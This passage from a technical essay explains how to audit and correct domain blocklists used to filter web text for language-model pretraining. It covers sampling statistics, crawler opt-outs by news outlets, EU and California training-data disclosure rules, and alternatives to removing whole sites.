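- No one has compared blocking by registrable domain with blocking by host, although the choice can decide whether a million blog posts stay in the corpus.
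- All the with-and-without experiments in this section used English text, so there is no comparable evidence for languages in which one outlet supplies a large share of the pages.

A test of a reliability filter would need three versions of the model: one trained on everything, one without the low-rated outlets, and one without an equal amount of text from randomly chosen news outlets. With only the first two, a researcher couldn't tell whether a change came from removing unreliable news in particular or from having less news overall. All three versions would also need the same fine-tuning, since a difference that disappears at that stage wouldn't reach users.

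The easiest missing experiment may not require new pretraining. Anyone who still has Fan's models could give the versions trained with and without news publishers the same fine-tuning, then test both on the 239 policy questions that Ceron and colleagues used.

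## How to audit and correct a source blocklist

Checking whether a blocklist removes the right websites takes far less work than measuring its effect on a model, which requires many training runs. An auditor needs the list, a web crawl and people who can read the pages. The work has seven steps.

1. Save a dated copy of the list and note which category each entry came from. Write down the reason for removing each category in words a stranger could apply, because nobody can call a removal wrong without a stated reason.
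2. Run the list on unfiltered pages, using the same matching code as the real pipeline. Count the matches, and count how many of them the other filters would have kept.
3. Rank the matched sites by pages lost and inspect the ones at the top.
4. Draw one random sample of removed pages and another of removed sites.
5. Have people who know the language judge both samples.
6. Compare the corpus before and after by language, region, topic and political leaning.
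7. Publish the counts and errors, correct the list, and run it again.

The two counts in step 2 can differ a lot. About 15% of Olmo 3's documents got through the filters. If the matched pages passed at the same rate, dropping a list that matched 10 million pages would bring back only about 1.5 million.

The ranking in step 3 depends on what counts as one site. Many programs find registrable domains with the Public Suffix List, which treats blogspot.com as an ending like .co.uk, so each of Blogspot's roughly 17 million blogs counts as a separate registrable domain. If a blocklist blocks all of Blogspot with a single entry, a ranking by registrable domain splits the loss into millions of tiny ones. Ranking by list entry as well, as RefinedWeb's developers did, puts the combined loss at the top.

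### Why an audit needs two samples

In an invented example, a blocklist removes 10 million pages from 100,000 sites. Of these sites, 2,000 don't fit the list's stated reason for blocking. They make up 2% of the sites but supply 40% of the removed pages, or 4 million. Twenty of them are big blogging and news platforms with 3.6 million pages in all, and the other 1,980 are small sites with about 200 pages each.

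To estimate the share of wrong sites, the auditor draws *n* sites with equal probability. For a margin of error *d* at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the expected error rate. With *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.01, this gives 753, so it takes about 750 sites to estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point. The size of the list hardly matters: the same number would do for RefinedWeb's 4.6 million entries, provided the auditor draws only from entries that matched something. The error rate matters more. If it were 10%, the same precision would take about 3,460 sites.

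A sample of 750 sites would contain about 15 errors, so an auditor who stopped there would report that the list is 98% right. But the sample would have only a 14% chance of including any of the 20 platforms that cause most of the damage.

In a sample of 750 removed pages, about 300 would come from wrongly blocked sites, 270 of them on the platforms. The margin of error is wider here, at 3.5 points, but that is precise enough to show that 40% is too much. The sample would contain only about 30 pages from the small sites, too few to judge them reliably.

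The auditor now exempts the 20 platforms.

| | Before | After 20 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sites removed | 100,000 | 99,980 |
| Wrong sites | 2,000 (2.0%) | 1,980 (2.0%) |
| Pages removed | 10 million | 6.4 million |
| Pages from wrong sites | 4 million (40%) | 0.4 million (6.3%) |

The page-weighted error falls by more than four fifths, but the domain-weighted error doesn't change. A developer who reports only the page-weighted error can truthfully claim a large improvement, even though the owners of 1,980 small sites see none.

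Neither sample reveals sites that should be on the list but aren't. To find those, the auditor has to read pages that the filter kept, which is slow when the unwanted material is rare. Mendu and colleagues counted 0.9% of FineWeb's pages as toxic sexual content, so 750 kept pages would include about seven. A classifier can pick out suspicious pages for people to read, but the auditor then gets a list of misses rather than an error rate.

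### Judging the sampled sites

Judges should see the text as the crawler saved it, because a domain may have changed hands since. As far as OSCAR's makers could tell, this had happened to many of the mislabeled sites in OSCAR. It also helps to mix in unlisted sites without identifying them, because judges who know that every site is on an adult list will tend to find something adult in each one.

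Each judge should answer separately whether the site fits the written reason and whether a model should learn from it. The first question is mostly factual, so if two judges often disagree about it, the written reason is probably too vague. Disagreement on the second is normal. One judge may find a sex-education site unsuitable even though it doesn't fit "pornography", and the audit should record that as a policy dispute, not an error in the list.

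The languages the judges read limit what an audit can conclude, and so does the number of sites sampled in each language. If 5% of the 750 sampled sites are Thai, that is only about 37 sites. Even if a Thai reader found no mistakes among them, the true error rate for Thai could be as high as 8%. An auditor needs a separate sample for each language of interest.

The work is manageable for one language. At an assumed five minutes per site, two people judging 750 sites each would need 125 hours in all. Thirty languages would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, and readers of some languages will be hard to find.

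### Comparing the corpus before and after

An audit should report each group's removal rate alongside its share of the corpus, because a blocklist that removes little overall can still remove much of a rare subject or language. For example, if a corpus of one billion pages includes one million in a small language and the list removes 200,000 of those, the language's share falls only from 0.10% to about 0.08%, but its removal rate is 20%.

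A high removal rate still doesn't prove that the list treats a group badly, since spammers may simply favour that language. The samples from the previous steps settle this. If *N* is the number of pages a group had, *R* the number removed and *e* the fraction of those removals that the judges found wrong, the group's wrongful loss is

$$W=\frac{eR}{N}$$

At a removal rate of 20%, the small language has wrongly lost 1% of its pages if *e* = 0.05 and 18% if *e* = 0.9.

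Sorting pages into groups introduces errors because language detectors make mistakes and a server's location is a poor guide to a site's region. Wettig and colleagues built their topic classifiers for English.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured political leaning with a score that Ronald Robertson and colleagues derived from half a million Twitter accounts matched to American voter records. A domain scores −1 if only registered Democrats shared links to it, +1 if only Republicans did, and 0 if both did equally. Because the score is based on who shares a site's links, it doesn't depend on raters' opinions of what the site publishes. This makes it useful for auditing a blocklist that comes from raters, since checking NewsGuard's list against NewsGuard's scores would not be an independent test. But the score exists for only about 15,000 domains, and it would be meaningless for a Thai newspaper.

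### What outsiders can check

An auditor without a developer's private data can do parts of this on open corpora. For the ranking step, they can match a blocklist against the domain counts that Hagar and Bandy published for 96 Common Crawl snapshots and see which domains would lose the most pages, without downloading any text. Repeating this with counts from several years shows whether a site was already large when somebody listed it. Domain counts can't show what an entry for a single host or address would remove, however, and the auditor still has to fetch the sampled pages from the archive to read them.

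An auditor can use the second dataset, which has the addresses in C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX, to look for signs that a blocklist removed a domain. If a domain has thousands of pages in the raw crawl and in C4 but none in RefinedWeb, the Toulouse blocklist is an obvious possible explanation, and the auditor can check whether the domain is on it. There may be another explanation, because C4 and RefinedWeb come from different crawls and passed through different text filters.

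Some corpora don't keep the address each document came from, so no one can trace their text back to websites. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten corpora, reports that C4, OSCAR and the English part of mC4, C4's multilingual successor, keep these addresses, but the copy of OpenWebText it examined doesn't. The analysis also shows that text is spread very unevenly over domains. Its quantiles for C4 include domains with 26, 964 and 137,117 tokens. A random sample of sites from such a corpus will therefore look very different from a random sample of pages.

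### Telling a list's effect from publishers' opt-outs

A news site may be missing from a corpus because a developer blocklisted it or because its publisher refused the crawler, and these two causes skew the corpus in different directions.

For the 2024 paper *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 websites and found a rise in restrictions aimed at AI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that robots.txt files restricted only 5% of C4 at the time, but the share was 45% when the audit also counted sites' terms of service, which are written for people and hard for a crawler to interpret. Those figures are out of date, particularly for news.

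Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets in 2025 and compared them with the outlets' entries at Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows how many outlets refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training-data crawler.

| Outlets | Refuse GPTBot |
|---|---|
| All | 34.2% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
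| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The same month, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) reported in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Misinformation sites more often lack the file. Across all working sites, the shares are about 58% and 7%. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

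So reliable news sites do withdraw more often, by a wide margin. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both take their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also excluded plainly left- and right-leaning outlets from their reputable group, so their comparison is partly between centrist and partisan sites. Popularity explains some of the gap too, since big sites refuse crawlers more often than small ones. It can't explain most of it, because even among the thousand most visited sites of all kinds, only 25.2% refuse GPTBot.

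Some sites refuse to serve pages to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers, which their robots.txt files may not show. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refused both of the Anthropic crawlers they tried. Among the sites that refused, nearly half of the reputable ones had announced it in robots.txt, compared with fewer than 2% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites are therefore somewhat less open than their robots.txt files suggest.

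Opt-outs also affect developers unequally. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among other papers, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and block others. A university team working from Common Crawl has no such agreement.

The effect on finished corpora is harder to measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of FineWeb's tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the first release for 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. (Their discussion section gives much larger increases, which don't match these results.) They don't claim that opt-outs caused either change, and the crawl changed in other ways over those years. They found no drop in educational quality. The share of FineWeb's tokens that would qualify for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022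 and 9.7% since.

An audit that ignores opt-outs can get the direction of a blocklist's effect wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable news sites of equal size. At the rates in the table, 446 reliable and 963 unreliable sites still allow the crawler, so reliable sites supply 32% of the crawled news. A blocklist then removes 30% of the remaining unreliable sites, which raises the reliable share to 40%. An auditor who compares only the web (50% reliable) with the final corpus (40%) will blame the blocklist for a drop that the opt-outs caused and the blocklist partly reversed.

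An auditor can separate the effect of a blocklist from that of sites refusing to be crawled. Sites that refused Common Crawl aren't in its archive for that month, so applying the blocklist to the raw crawl shows only what the blocklist removes. Common Crawl also archives the robots.txt files it fetches, with their dates, so the auditor can check whether a missing site had refused.

More than 20% of the pre-2024 tokens that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled from FineWeb-Edu came from pages that their domains had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. If a developer applies such later refusals to old crawls, the auditor should separately count the sites removed only by the blocklist, only by a refusal, and by both. Correcting the blocklist should restore only the first group, because the owners of the other sites have refused crawling.

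### What the EU's training-data summaries reveal

Auditing the largest commercial models this way would require their developers to disclose which sites they used and which they rejected. European law now requires some disclosure of the sites used. Companies that have released a general-purpose model on the EU market since August 2, 2025 must publish a summary of its training content, and those with older models have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

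The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires AI developers that crawl the web to name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. These lists would be valuable to an auditor, since a domain's presence proves that the developer didn't exclude the whole site.

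A site's absence from the domain list is weak evidence that the developer blocklisted it. The site may be too small for the top 10%, its owner may have refused the crawler, or the developer may have licensed its text, which goes in another part of the form. The developer may also have taken the site's pages from Common Crawl. The list covers only what the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it, so a model trained entirely on public archives needs no domain list.

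The template has no field for excluded sites. The nearest is a section on removing illegal content, where companies describe measures such as "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" in general terms. That section expressly leaves out data selection meant to make a model more capable, so it doesn't cover quality filters. It apparently wouldn't cover a reliability list either, because unreliable news is mostly legal. Companies that use part of a public dataset must also indicate their general approach to selecting that part, and this is the only place where a blocklist applied to Common Crawl should appear. The Commission explains the gaps by the need to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies curate their data.

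The rule on domain names was unclear from the start. Companies couldn't tell whether to rank domains separately for text, images and video or all together, or how to measure the size of the content (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*).

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills the field for domain names with kinds of site, such as patent repositories, legal and government resources and "region-specific portals", and names no domains. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl.

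According to the summary, OpenAI uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for counterfeiting and piracy "as a signal" when deciding which websites to leave out. This disclosure goes beyond what the form requires and lets outsiders look up which sites were at risk of exclusion. They still can't tell which of those sites OpenAI removed or what other signals it used. An American list is also a little odd in a European document, because the EU's code of practice refers to sites that European courts and authorities have condemned.

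Anthropic discloses even less about its sources. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reviews the company's summary for that model, notes that Common Crawl is the only dataset Anthropic names and that the summary doesn't describe the crawled content in enough detail.

More AI developers now publish the required summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, including some from all six of those companies, and lists 46 models that still lack one. Small developers of open models get the best grades. The French company Pleias has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while GPT-6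 Astra has a C+ and a D+. These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, so a company can get an A+ without naming any site it excluded.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Stricter enforcement could produce real domain lists, but not answers to questions that aren't on the form.

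California's law, in force since January 2026, goes further in one respect by requiring a summary that covers cleaning and filtering. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early disclosures under both laws vague, and argues that more detail about contents wouldn't be enough, because people who know what is in a dataset still don't know why a developer chose it or how they could contest the choice. That seems right for blocklists. The owner of a cookery site could learn from a bare list of removed domains that the site was gone, but not whether the reason was malware, a confusion of names or a decision about the whole platform.

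A useful disclosure could be a short statement of each list's name, its version and the categories used, the matching rule, the number of pages removed and the exceptions. This reveals hardly anything secret if the developer uses a public list like Toulouse's. Developers with their own lists have more reason for caution, because spammers who can read a list will know when to move to a new domain, and a site publicly labelled unreliable may sue. These developers could still answer individual site owners who ask. The Commission already recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. Developers could give the reason for an exclusion in the same reply.

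### Alternatives to removing a site

When an audit finds sites that were listed by mistake, developers can remove them from the blocklist. For sites that are doubtful or only partly objectionable, they also have milder options than blocking the whole site.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exception list | a few days of reading, repeated for each new version | small sites that nobody inspected |
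| Labels instead of removal | storing every page | each user of the corpus still has to decide |
| Lower sampling weight | choosing the weight | a wrongly listed site still loses most of its text |
| Address shown in training | about 1% more tokens | the model still reads the objectionable pages |
| Local curators | hundreds of hours | the curators have preferences too |
| Appeals | staff for as long as the list is in use | owners who never learn of the listing |

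Exceptions recover the most text for the least work, but they need matching rules as careful as the blocklist's own. An exception for a whole blogging platform restores a soup blog but also an erotica blog, so the developer should keep any blocklist entries for individual hosts on that platform. OSCAR's makers chose labels, which suit people who publish a corpus for others, but a developer about to train a model would still have to decide what to exclude.

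A lower sampling weight means training on a random part of a site's pages. Under the inequality in the first section this never makes sense, because the expected cost changes in a straight line with the share of pages kept, and the best choice is always all or nothing. It makes sense if the first pages from a site teach a model more than later ones do. Suppose the value of a good site grows with the square root of *w*, the share kept. The expected cost is then

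$$C(w)=pKw+(1-p)R\left(1-\sqrt{w}\right)$$

and it is lowest at

$$w=\left(\frac{(1-p)R}{2pK}\right)^2$$

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When the developer is completely unsure (*p* = 0.5) and considers both errors equally bad, the best share is a quarter of the pages. At *p* = 0.8 it drops to 1.6%. The square root is an assumption and nobody has measured the real curve, but some flattening is likely, since a site's thousandth article on a subject rarely adds as much as its first.

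A developer can instead keep the page and put its domain in front of the text during training, so the model can learn which claims and styles go with which sites. This adds perhaps five tokens to a page of 430, the average in C4. The developer can later steer the model by placing a trusted domain at the start of a prompt. This method keeps propaganda in the training data for anyone who wants a model to recognise it, but a user could also generate more propaganda by putting the propaganda site's domain in the prompt. It might also strengthen the preferences for named outlets that Khan and colleagues found in models trained in the ordinary way.

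Local curators are the best answer to the language problem, but they are also the hardest to organise. The BigScience research project used them to build the corpus for BLOOM, an open model released in 2022 that covers 46 human languages. Speakers of many of these languages proposed sources and chose filter settings for their own language, but the project could draw on hundreds of researchers, many of them volunteers. It takes less work to have one reader per language check only the largest sites, as TildeOpen's developers did with the 300 most frequent ones. For 34 languages that is 10,200 sites, or 850 hours at five minutes each. A second reader would double the hours but is worth adding where politics is involved, because a single curator who dislikes the opposition press can do more harm in a small language than the Toulouse list did.

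Only an appeal can reveal a mistake that no auditor sampled. To appeal, a site's owner has to be able to look up the domain and see why it was listed. Someone other than the person who listed the site should decide the appeal by a stated date. Most appeals may well come from casinos and pornographers, and a reviewer can reject these quickly if the written reasons for listing the sites are clear.

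If an appeal exposes an error in a public list, the developer should also report it to the list's maintainers. If the maintainers of the Toulouse list accept a correction, for example, everyone who downloads the next version receives it.
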